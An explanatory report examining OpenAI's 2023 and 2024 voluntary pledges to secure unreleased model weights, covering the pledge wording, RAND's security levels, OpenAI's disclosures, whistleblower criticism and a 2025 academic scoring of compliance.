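# OpenAI's voluntary commitments to protect unreleased model weights

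## What OpenAI promised in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI has twice publicly promised governments that it would protect the weights of AI models it has not released. It made the first promise at the White House on 21 July 2023 with six other companies, and the second at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 with 15 other organisations. Both promises are voluntary, and only a few sentences in each concern weights. Those sentences raise three questions that are easy to confuse: whether OpenAI says it complied, whether anyone outside the company can check, and whether the weights are secure.

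### Model weights and how a company can lose them

Training an AI model means running very large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers improve. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), explained that a thief would want the weights more than an AI company's other secrets because they are the product of all its spending on data, algorithms and computing power. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid that expense and need only computers to run the model, at an estimated cost below half a cent per 750 words or so, and knowledge of its basic design, which the thief might work out from the weights.

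A company can sell access to a model and still keep its weights unreleased. Customers send text to the developer's servers through an API, a connection between computer programs, and get an answer back, while the weights stay on the servers. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a statement in which OpenAI gave this as its reason for offering its most capable models by API. A model can therefore be "unreleased" even if very large numbers of people use it every day, as long as nobody outside the company can download its weights.

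Nobody can recall a copy of a model's weights once it is out. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted that developers who publish weights on purpose can take the files off a hosting site, but people who have already downloaded them can keep sharing them. The same is true of a stolen copy. The developer also can't see what people do with the model, refuse their requests or close their accounts. By 2024, RAND had counted one certain leak of a leading model and one debatable one, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

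RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights. An outside hacker has to break in, for example through unpatched software, a stolen password or a supplier's tampered code, then reach the weights and move a very large file out unnoticed. An insider threat is the risk that an employee, contractor or other person with legitimate access steals, leaks or alters the weights. Insiders don't face most of those obstacles, and what they do can look like ordinary work. Software patches do little to stop someone with a valid login. It helps more to give fewer people access, to let staff use a model through tools that make copying hard, and to monitor what they do with it.

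The two threats overlap in practice. A hacker using an employee's password looks like the employee, and RAND counted bribery, extortion and getting a candidate hired among the methods open to outside attackers. An OpenAI case from October 2026 shows some of this overlap. US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to the court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), Alfozan had also used a staff-only AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him. The reported charge concerns eavesdropping, not weights, and has not been proven.

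### The White House pledge, clause by clause

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments made by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI reprinted the full text on its website in *Moving AI governance forward*, where Anna Makanju, its vice-president of global affairs, described the commitments as "specific and concrete practices". The third commitment covers model weights. Its heading commits the companies to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", which is a promise of effort and money, but the text under the heading commits them to more.

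The commitment begins with a general standard, under which companies will treat the unreleased weights of models in scope as "core intellectual property" for their business. This standard depends on how well each company already protects its most valuable secrets, so a firm that guards its trade secrets badly could guard its weights just as badly and still meet it. The phrase also frames theft as a commercial loss. RAND argued that the public has a separate stake, because a sufficiently capable model in the wrong hands could become a matter of national security, and a company weighing only its own losses may spend too little on preventing that.

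The first of the three duties is to limit access to people "whose job function requires it". The White House did not say how many people that should be, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about the number. Some thought weights cannot be secure unless a company limits access to people numbering in the low tens, while others thought such a limit unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The duty also does not specify the kind of access. Most work with a model does not require the ability to read and copy the full weights, so a company could let many people use a model while letting very few read or copy its weights.

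The company must also establish a "robust insider threat detection program", consistent with the protection it gives its most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets. This standard, too, depends on the company's own practice. Detection is also narrower than prevention, so a program that reliably identified thieves only after they had taken a copy of the weights would arguably satisfy the wording.

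Lastly, the company must provide an "appropriately secure environment" for storing the weights and for working with them, which should make an "unsanctioned release" less likely. This covers weights in use as well as in storage, which matters because a model that serves customers is in use around the clock. The word "unsanctioned" leaves the company free to publish weights whenever it chooses, so Meta, which let users freely download some of its most advanced models, could sign the same text as OpenAI. The White House came closest to limiting this freedom in its fact sheet of the same day, kept in the policy archive AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). It said the companies agreed that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*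 that the announcement did not explain how a company should make that decision.

A generative model falls under these duties only if it is "overall more powerful" than the "current industry frontier". The White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the promises covered only the next generation of models. "Current" most naturally means July 2023, but the text does not rule out a frontier that moves with each release. It also includes no test for "overall more powerful".

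This promise did not cover GPT-4. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 without releasing its weights, but the promise applied only to models stronger than the existing frontier, which included GPT-4. OpenAI could therefore have guarded GPT-4's weights carelessly without breaking the promise. The promise does cover a stronger successor, both during training and after OpenAI begins selling access to it, because customers never receive the weights. If OpenAI chooses to publish that model's weights, the promise covers them until publication.

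Eight more companies signed in September 2023, under a different scope. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) sets the threshold at the most advanced model that the signing company itself has produced, so it also covers new models from companies well behind the leaders. OpenAI's best model was already on the July list, so the two wordings would have covered much the same successors.

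The pledge has no fixed end date. The companies said they intended it to stay in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. Nobody has the job of deciding when that has happened, and the text does not specify whether a state or foreign law would count. That omission began to matter once California and the European Union passed their own laws. The Biden administration's executive order on AI was rescinded after the change of president, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody undid the companies' commitments.

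The pledge's biggest gap is that it provides no way to tell whether a company has kept it. It sets no standard for "robust" or "appropriately secure" protection. Wang and colleagues found that only the sixth of the eight commitments, on public reporting, requires companies to publish what they have done, so a company could fully meet the weights commitment and leave no public evidence of it. Of the 16 signatories they scored, 11 received zero on the weights commitment. The White House created no body to monitor compliance and attached no penalty. Davis Wright Tremaine saw one indirect route to enforcement through the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act and has previously treated broken public promises as violations. Such a case would presumably have to show that a company's security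 was not "robust", without an agreed standard for the term.

### What Seoul repeated and what it added

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit. The 16 signatories included China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), presented the text as building on the US commitments, among others. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

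AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which reproduces the full text, mentions unreleased weights in two places. The first is a paragraph before the numbered commitments, where the signatories affirm that they will implement "current best practices". They list the same eight items as the White House commitments, in the same order. The item on weights copies the heading of the 2023 pledge almost word for word but omits the details beneath it. The Seoul document never mentions limiting access by job function or storing weights in a secure environment, and it replaces the insider threat detection program with the word "safeguards". This passage added nothing of substance on weights for a company that had already signed in 2023.

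The second mention, in commitment III, is new. Signatories promise to explain how they will identify and implement measures that keep risks within defined thresholds, including "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". This is part of a broader commitment to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next AI summit, in France in early 2025. Under commitment II, the framework sets the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. Under commitment IV, each organisation says what it will do if a model reaches them, which in the extreme means not developing or deploying the model at all. Commitment VI requires signatories to adhere to the first five commitments and assign people and resources to the task. Security for weights should therefore increase with a model's capabilities, whereas the White House pledge applied the same standard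 to every model in scope.

Commitment VII of the Seoul text also calls for public transparency on how organisations implement commitments I to VI. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, but they should then share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. Details of how a company guards its weights are an obvious candidate for this exception. OpenAI therefore had to give the public some account of the security controls in its safety framework, but it did not have to report on its insider-threat safeguards as such, because the best-practices paragraph falls outside commitments I to VI.

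The Seoul commitments cover a wider range of models than the 2023 White House commitments. They apply to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, while the White House text covers only models stronger than those. The Seoul document has no expiry clause. It also has no outside monitor or penalty, although under commitment VIII, organisations are asked to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their adherence.

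OpenAI already had a framework of its own, the Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks that it had adopted the year before. In the UK government's press release, Makanju likened the commitments to that policy. In February 2025, just before the French summit, OpenAI wrote in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it was still committed to keeping the promises it had made at earlier summits.

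### A scale for "robust"

Neither text includes a way to measure security, but RAND proposed one in 2024, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could likely stop. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the controls it adds |
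|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers only, mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees and other insiders | An insider threat program, software that hinders copying, approval by more than one person |
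| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weight storage, supervised access for everyone |

On this scale, the promise of "robust insider threat detection" requires at least SL3, where protection against insiders begins. RAND left insider threats out of SL2 and called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that had done everything SL1 and SL2 require would have respectable ordinary security but would still fall short of any serious reading of the promise. If the signatories had promised SL3 for every model in scope, an outside auditor could at least have checked the claim against a list of requirements.

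The scale would not have settled every dispute. RAND said its lists were a starting point for security teams, not a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed most about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND did not say which level a given model needs. In 2024 it judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. Others have since begun to turn SL5 into detailed requirements in a first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

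## OpenAI's first reports and its critics, to the end of 2024

OpenAI first reported on its White House pledge on 26 October 2023, three months after making it, in a paper for the UK AI Safety Summit. It published more about its security in May and June 2024. That summer and autumn, journalists and former employees described serious weaknesses, though some dated from before the pledge or concerned secrets other than weights.

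### The paper for the UK summit

OpenAI (2023) wrote in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* that it was "continuing to invest" in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards for unreleased weights. The sentence repeats the heading of the White House commitment almost word for word. The word "continuing" suggests that the work began before the pledge, and OpenAI did not identify anything it had changed since.

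OpenAI was more specific about who held the weights. It said it distributed the weights of its most powerful models only to Microsoft, its technology partner, and that other companies could use those models only through the API. The secure environment OpenAI had pledged to maintain therefore extended beyond the company, and the safety of the weights depended partly on Microsoft's staff and systems. Microsoft had signed the same pledge, but OpenAI did not describe how Microsoft protected the weights.

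The paper also listed more ordinary security measures. OpenAI hired outside firms to try to break into its systems (penetration testing) and paid members of the public between $200 and $20,000 for reporting flaws. Auditors examined its security under SOC 2, a common standard for companies that handle customers' data, and customers could read the audit reports on an OpenAI website. These reports gave outsiders something to check, but OpenAI presented the audits as part of its protection of personal information, and a company could pass one and still let too many employees copy its weights. OpenAI also had a $1 million grant program for outside cybersecurity research.

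Nothing in the paper described limiting access to weights by job function. On detecting insider threats, OpenAI offered only the general phrase about safeguards.

By October 2023, OpenAI treated at least one of its models as covered by the pledge. In the paper, it described its testing of the image generator DALL-E 3 as "within the scope of our voluntary commitments" and called DALL-E 3 its first major public release of a new model since signing. The model's predecessor, DALL-E 2, was on the White House list of existing frontier models.

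### Six measures for the future

In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (3 May 2024), OpenAI explained why weights are harder to protect than some other valuable files. Cryptocurrency owners and the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites can keep their most important cryptographic keys permanently offline. Weights are of little use offline, because they have to be on the machines that answer customers' requests over the internet and on those that researchers use to train new models. A thief could attack either. Encryption protects a stored copy, but a computer must decrypt the weights to run the model.

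OpenAI then proposed six measures. The last column of the table matches each one to the nearest of the three duties.

| Measure | What it would involve | Nearest duty |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing for AI chips | Chips that can prove they are genuine, with weights encrypted until an authorised chip loads them | Secure environment |
| Network and tenant isolation | Sensitive systems that work offline, and barriers against other cloud customers and the cloud provider's own staff | Secure environment, limited access |
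| Datacentre security | Two-person rules, bans on carrying storage devices in or out, remote switches to isolate or wipe a site | Secure environment, insider threats |
| AI-specific audits | Security standards for the companies that host AI models | None directly, but audits would help outsiders check |
| AI for cyber defence | Models that search security records for signs of an attack | Insider threat detection |
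| Resilience and research | Overlapping controls, and research into ways of defeating them | Secure environment |

Most of this was a plan for the industry. OpenAI said the measures would require "research, investment, and commitment", and many of them depended on chipmakers and cloud companies. Chips that could keep weights encrypted in this way were only just reaching the market, and OpenAI called their success "far from given". It did report that it was already using its own models to analyse security records too numerous for human analysts to read. It did not say whether that analysis looked for disloyal employees as well as outside hackers.

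OpenAI's proposal on isolation was far from the completely isolated storage network at the top of RAND's scale. OpenAI argued that the usual term for such isolation, "airgap", was too vague and understated the compromises involved in running an AI service. It preferred flexible isolation, which would let the most sensitive work run without an internet connection while administrators kept carefully designed access.

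Later that month, in a statement for the Seoul summit, OpenAI (2024) said that it restricted access to training environments and valuable algorithmic secrets to people who needed to know. This came closer to the first duty, although the statement did not mention weights. OpenAI also acknowledged that, as it moved towards its next frontier model, it would need to improve its security "to ultimately be resilient to sophisticated state actor attacks". It was therefore not claiming to have reached RAND's SL4, which the White House pledge did not require.

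### AccessManager and the research environment

OpenAI gave its most detailed account on 5 June 2024 in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, which described the systems, built on Microsoft's Azure cloud, that the company used to train frontier models. In language close to the pledge's, OpenAI called unreleased weights "core intellectual property" and said it protected them within a "secure environment".

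The main control on access was a service called AccessManager, which employees used to request access to sensitive resources, such as the storage that held weights. Each resource had a policy that determined who could approve requests, and for weights, more than one person had to agree. The permission expired after a set period unless the employee renewed it. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest more specific permissions, which people then checked, so that staff would rely less on broad ones.

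AccessManager is the strongest evidence from this period that OpenAI was carrying out the first duty. RAND also lists approval by more than one person among its SL3 controls. But OpenAI did not say how many people had access to weights, or how approvers decided whether a person's job required it. Even a strict approval process can leave hundreds of people with access if approvers grant most requests.

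OpenAI described several controls that fit the duty to provide a secure environment. The storage for weights had a private connection to OpenAI's network, which reduced its exposure to the internet. The research environment could send data only to approved internet destinations, which would make it harder to move stolen weights out. OpenAI ran some riskier tasks inside an extra layer of isolation and required more than one person to approve changes to the code that controlled its infrastructure.

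The second duty, to run an insider threat detection program, remained the hardest to assess. OpenAI said it had a "mosaic of detective controls" and deliberately withheld the details. It also said its login system could flag unusual behaviour. Secrecy is reasonable, since a dishonest employee who knew what triggered an alarm could avoid it, but it meant outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had a robust program for catching insiders or a set of general alarms.

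OpenAI introduced its list of protections for weights with "These measures may include", and said that exceptions were sometimes vital for research and that other controls would compensate for them. The word "may" probably matters little for AccessManager, because OpenAI stated elsewhere in the same post that access to weight storage "requires multi-party approval". A bigger limitation is that the post covers only the research environment. The pledge also applies to the servers that answer customers' requests, which OpenAI had identified a month earlier as a second target for thieves.

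Outsiders could not confirm much of the account either. OpenAI said that a leading security consultancy had tested the research environment, but it did not name the firm or publish the results. It was still "exploring compliance regimes", meaning that it had not yet settled on a standard for auditing how it protected weights. It also did not say when it began using AccessManager, so the service may have predated the pledge. In a February 2025 report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) cited its public description of this security architecture as part of its record.

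### The first anniversary

Outside reviews of the pledge's first year contained little about weights. The news site Transformer called adherence "patchy" across the signatories in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies, told the site that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly. He criticized OpenAI for excluding problems with the models themselves from its rewards for reporting flaws, but that issue falls under a separate commitment. Rewards for reporting ordinary software flaws could still help protect weights, since thieves can exploit such flaws to get in.

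Speaking about safety testing, Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that companies disclosed too little for outsiders to track their compliance. Companies did publish some material on testing. Compliance is even harder to track for the protection of weights, because companies have a legitimate reason to keep the details secret.

On 22 July 2024, a year and a day after the White House announcement, the Office of Senator Schatz (2024) published a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, from US senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King. The senators asked what protections OpenAI had, or planned, to stop criminals or foreign adversaries from stealing an AI model, and whether employees had raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity. They also requested documents showing how OpenAI planned to meet its commitments to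 the White House.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. He said the company was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process" and pointed to a new safety and security committee, which was reviewing OpenAI's processes (NDTV, 2024). NDTV's report covers his answers on computing power for safety research and on employment agreements, but doesn't mention any answer on the theft of models.

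In another letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) gave more of Kwon's reply. They wrote that OpenAI had told the senators about an "Integrity Line", introduced in March 2024, through which staff could raise concerns anonymously. They asked how many reports it had received and how many had reached the board. Such a hotline could reveal a security weakness, but only if a colleague noticed and reported it. The pledge called for an insider threat detection program, which would also have to catch a thief whom nobody suspected.

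### The 2023 breach and Aschenbrenner's memo

The senators had cited a New York Times report of 4 July 2024, which revealed that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The story also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two anonymous people familiar with the incident said the hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed it, but did not reach the systems where the company built and kept its AI.

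Executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had begun investing in security "years before ChatGPT" and was still working to understand the risks and become more resilient.

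The breach did not violate the pledge, because it happened months before July 2023 and, by the Times's account, the hacker did not get any weights. The stolen information could still have helped a later thief run a copied model. Even if the breach had come later, the executives' silence would not have violated the weights commitment, which does not require companies to disclose intrusions. Fortune (2024) reported the breach alongside a flaw in an OpenAI app, which the company fixed by encrypting users' conversations. That flaw concerned customers' data, so it also falls outside the weights commitment.

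Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, wrote a memo about the company's security. In a June 2024 podcast interview, described in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said he had thought that security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. According to the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner shared the memo with the board after a major security incident and then received a formal warning from human resources, which called his worries about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

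OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024, and the two sides disagree about why. Aschenbrenner said the company accused him of leaking a document. He described it as a brainstorming paper on future safety and security measures, which he said he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. NDTV quoted him as saying that OpenAI had made clear the memo was "a major reason" for his dismissal. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

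The reason for the dismissal is weak evidence of whether the weights were safe. The date of the memo matters more, but the Times reported only that it came after the early-2023 breach, so it could have come before or after the pledge. If it came afterwards, a general failure to protect weights would have affected any model covered by the pledge that OpenAI was training at the time. But Aschenbrenner was concerned with foreign states, and the pledge did not specify which attackers a company had to stop. In its statement for the Seoul summit, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed better defences against sophisticated state attackers, which supports part of his case but not his stronger description of the existing defences.

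His concern about espionage also bears on insider threats. The Times noted that federal and California law prevents OpenAI from excluding employees because of their nationality, and Knight said the company needed "the best and brightest minds", which "comes with some risks". A company that cannot screen employees by nationality has to rely more on limiting each employee's access and detecting misuse.

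### Saunders's testimony

Employees who knew about security weaknesses had reasons to stay quiet. Warren and Trahan described exit agreements under which departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had dropped these terms, and Kwon told the senators that it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. Confidentiality rules still applied. The small number of public complaints before then is therefore weak evidence that security was good.

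William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years, made the most serious public allegation about access to weights. On 17 September 2024, he told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had not made internal security a priority. Saunders (2024) wrote in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that there were "long periods of time" when vulnerabilities would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced AI systems, including GPT-4.

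Saunders was describing conditions he had seen inside the company, and his allegation directly concerns the first duty. If hundreds of engineers can bypass the controls, official permissions do not determine who can take the weights. He did not say that anyone had stolen them, and he did not explain the vulnerabilities, so outsiders could not verify how serious they were.

He also gave no dates, and his three years of employment could include long periods before OpenAI made the pledge in July 2023. GPT-4, the one model he named, was outside the pledge even after that. His phrase "most advanced AI systems" might include a later model that was in scope, and a weakness that exposed GPT-4 could easily have exposed its successor if the same controls protected both. His testimony is strong evidence that OpenAI protected valuable weights poorly at some point, but showing that it broke its promise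 would also require evidence that the weakness continued after the pledge and affected a covered model.

The closest thing OpenAI had published to an answer to Saunders was its description of AccessManager, released three months before the hearing. The two accounts could both be true, since OpenAI may have introduced the service after the period Saunders described, or engineers may have been able to get around it. Saunders expected the company to respond that it was improving, but told the senators that he and other employees who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time. He asked Congress to require outside testing before and after a model's release and to create an independent oversight body.

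## A 2025 study scores the pledge, and OpenAI says more

In August 2025, Wang and three colleagues from Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities published the first comprehensive scoring of companies on the White House commitments. They ranked OpenAI first of 16 companies overall. On model weights, OpenAI met two of the three tests and failed the one on detecting insider threats. After the study's cut-off date but before its publication, OpenAI publicly claimed to have an insider threat detection program.

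### How the study worked

The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. For each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, they looked for public documents showing that the company had done what it promised. They gave one point if they found enough evidence and zero if they did not. They started with each company's blog posts, technical reports and policies, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for material they had missed.

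The researchers counted only what companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company controlled its own score by deciding what to disclose. For indicators about a particular model, they used the company's flagship at the end of 2024. OpenAI's was o1, which the pledge probably covered because it was stronger than GPT-4.

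Two of the researchers scored everything independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%. All four then settled the other 117 by discussion, so many of the points depended on judgement. Wang and colleagues called the initial agreement substantial, although two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording and to differences in how much detail companies published.

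OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points, one more than Anthropic and two more than Google. Apple, which signed only in July 2024, came last with four. Besides the point on insider threats, OpenAI lost points on reporting its models' limitations, describing appropriate uses, empowering a trust and safety team and helping citizens understand AI.

The overall ranking depends little on weight security, which accounts for only three of the 30 points. Meta earned 20 points without any of those three.

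### OpenAI's score on weights

The three indicators on weights match the three duties in the pledge. The researchers wrote a more specific test for each one.

| Duty | What a company had to show | OpenAI's result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure environment | Security controls that specifically protect weights | Met | Its accounts of its research environment |
| Limited access | Only authorised staff who need the weights for their role can reach them | Met | AccessManager, its internal service for approving access |
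| Insider threat detection | A detection program covering its models or AI services | Not met | "No evidence found" |

Some of these tests were strict. General cloud security did not count towards a secure environment, and restricting access to code or training data did not count as restricting access to weights. Nvidia sold insider-threat services but received no point because it did not clearly disclose using them on its own staff.

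The researchers were more lenient about quality. The pledge calls for a "robust" detection program and an "appropriately secure" environment, but a company could earn these points without showing that its measures met those descriptions. OpenAI's point for limited access also depends on a generous reading, because the company had not explained how approvers decided whose job required access.

The researchers listed one source beside their finding on insider threats, a 2024 article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". The headline suggests that OpenAI was already recruiting for this work. But a press article could not earn a point under the study's rules, and a job opening does not show that OpenAI had a working program.

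Anthropic and Microsoft also scored two out of three on weights. Anthropic was the only company whose documents indicated that it had an insider risk program, but it got no point for limiting access to weights. Microsoft, like OpenAI, got the points for a secure environment and limited access. Google and Amazon earned one point each.

### Why the industry average is both 17% and 23%

The study's abstract gives an average of 17% for the weights commitment, but its results section gives 22.9%. The same mismatch appears in the version that Wang and colleagues published in the proceedings of a 2025 conference on AI ethics. They did not explain it, but their tables suggest that it comes from Palantir, a data analysis company.

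The researchers gave Palantir all three points on weights by default in their tables because they did not consider it a developer of frontier models. Those points bring the total for the 16 companies to 11 of a possible 48, or 22.9%. Excluding them leaves 8 of 48, or 16.7%, which rounds to the 17% in the abstract.

Other figures support this explanation. The text gives Palantir an overall score of 36.7%, or 11 of 30 points, while the table gives it 47%, or 14 points, a difference of three points. The text also includes Palantir among the 11 companies with zero on weights, but only ten companies have zero in the table. The researchers probably changed Palantir's score and did not update every figure.

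The lower average better summarises what companies had disclosed, since Palantir received its three points without disclosing anything. But it makes the industry look worse than it needs to, because several signatories develop few models of their own and have little to protect. Wang and colleagues criticised the White House for asking such companies to secure weights. All eight points that companies earned went to five of the seven that had signed in July 2023, so those seven together earned 8 of 21 possible points, or 38%.

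### What the scores can show

A zero means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence of a safeguard, so OpenAI's zero on insider threats leaves open whether it had a program. The company might have had one and kept it secret, or published evidence that the researchers did not find. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that security concerns might explain some of the silence.

A score of one is also limited evidence, because it means only that the researchers considered the company's published statement sufficient. They did not inspect systems or interview staff, and they gave credit for positive steps even if the company was also doing something that contradicted them. William Saunders testified that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls, but his testimony could not lower the company's score because it came from a former employee and not from OpenAI.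 OpenAI would still get the point for AccessManager if engineers could get around it.

The method also rewards companies for talking about security, which carries some risk. Wang and colleagues accepted that complete openness about how a company protects its weights "could undermine that very security", but argued that companies could disclose more without weakening their security. Each of the three indicators had been met by at least one company, so others could presumably publish as much. This argument is persuasive for disclosing that an insider threat program exists, as Anthropic had already done, but weaker for disclosing evidence that the program works, since that might require details a thief could use.

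Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges require a public report, for example six months after signing, on what each company did to meet each commitment. They wanted these reports to show whether the pledge had led companies to do anything they would not have done otherwise.

### OpenAI's report to the G7

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI described its safeguards much more fully in answers to a questionnaire for the Hiroshima process, through which the G7 group of large democracies had agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) covers all three duties in the White House pledge, in language close to the pledge's own.

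OpenAI wrote that it treats unreleased weights as "core intellectual property" and grants access "only to individuals whose roles require it". It said it handles them exclusively in "appropriately secured infrastructure", and that a "robust insider threat detection program" supports these protections. This wording resembles the White House text partly because the questionnaire asked about limiting access to unreleased weights, keeping them in an "appropriately secure environment" and having an insider threat detection program. But the questions did not include the phrase "core intellectual property" or describe the detection program as "robust", as the White House text does.

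The report has more detail on insider threats than anything OpenAI had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI said it had a dedicated team with a program to prevent, detect and respond to these threats, including employee education, access controls, monitoring for unusual or high-risk activity, and the ability to investigate. A board committee oversaw the company's wider security program, which covered insider threats.

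OpenAI also said outside auditors reviewed its security at least once a year. It said it worked with partners such as the security firm SpecterOps on simulated attacks against its corporate, cloud and production systems. This goes beyond its June 2024 account, which covered only the research environment. But OpenAI did not say whether the auditors had examined the insider threat program or access to weights, and it did not publish their findings.

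Some of OpenAI's answer is less informative than it looks. OpenAI cited its six measures from May 2024 as its AI-specific security practices, but most of them were proposals for the industry. It also listed cryptographic protections among the controls in its secure environments, for example, without saying whether these protections kept weights encrypted until the weights reached an authorised chip.

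If the researchers had accepted this report, OpenAI would have scored three out of three on weights and 26 out of 30 overall, or 86.7%. They probably would have accepted it. Their test was whether a company had an insider threat detection program for its models or AI services, and OpenAI now said it had one protecting its weights. The researchers had already given OpenAI points based on similar descriptions. Their zero was still correct under their rules, because OpenAI made the statement three and a half months after the cut-off.

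The extra point would show that OpenAI had filled a gap in its public record. OpenAI did not say when it set up the program or the team, and both might have existed in 2023, so the point would not show that security had improved between December 2024 and April 2025. It also would not show that the program was robust, because OpenAI did not disclose how many people worked on it, which systems they monitored, or whether anyone had tested it by having an insider try to copy weights.

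Wang and colleagues found that companies often described how they met their commitments in general terms and offered no proof, which left each company to judge its own compliance. OpenAI's answers to the G7 are open to the same criticism, but they are more useful than its 2023 statement that it was "continuing to invest" in safeguards, because an employee, auditor or regulator could confirm or deny that OpenAI has a dedicated insider threat team. It would be much harder to prove that the company had stopped investing.

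### Security in the 2025 Preparedness Framework

OpenAI also updated its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, on 15 April 2025. The second version tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if, for example, it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical weapon.

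Any model that reaches High in any of the three categories must have security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard. OpenAI requires these controls during development, but most safeguards against misuse only before release. This makes sense because weights can be stolen before the public has heard of the model. For AI self-improvement, security controls are the only safeguard the framework specifically requires at the High level. OpenAI had not yet worked out what controls a Critical model would need, and said it would halt further development of such a model until it had.

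An appendix lists the controls. OpenAI says it will limit access according to job function and need to know, and will regularly review who has it. Staff must log in with more than one form of identification on company-managed devices. OpenAI will keep records of access, have staff on call around the clock to respond to security alerts, and require several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure. It also promises regular outside audits and public summaries of their findings.

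These controls fit the duties to limit access and keep weights in a secure environment. They fit insider threat detection less well. OpenAI says its practices protect against "external and internal adversaries", and access records could help it catch a dishonest employee, but the list does not include an insider threat program. The list also does not mention model weights, although controls on access to models and systems would naturally cover them.

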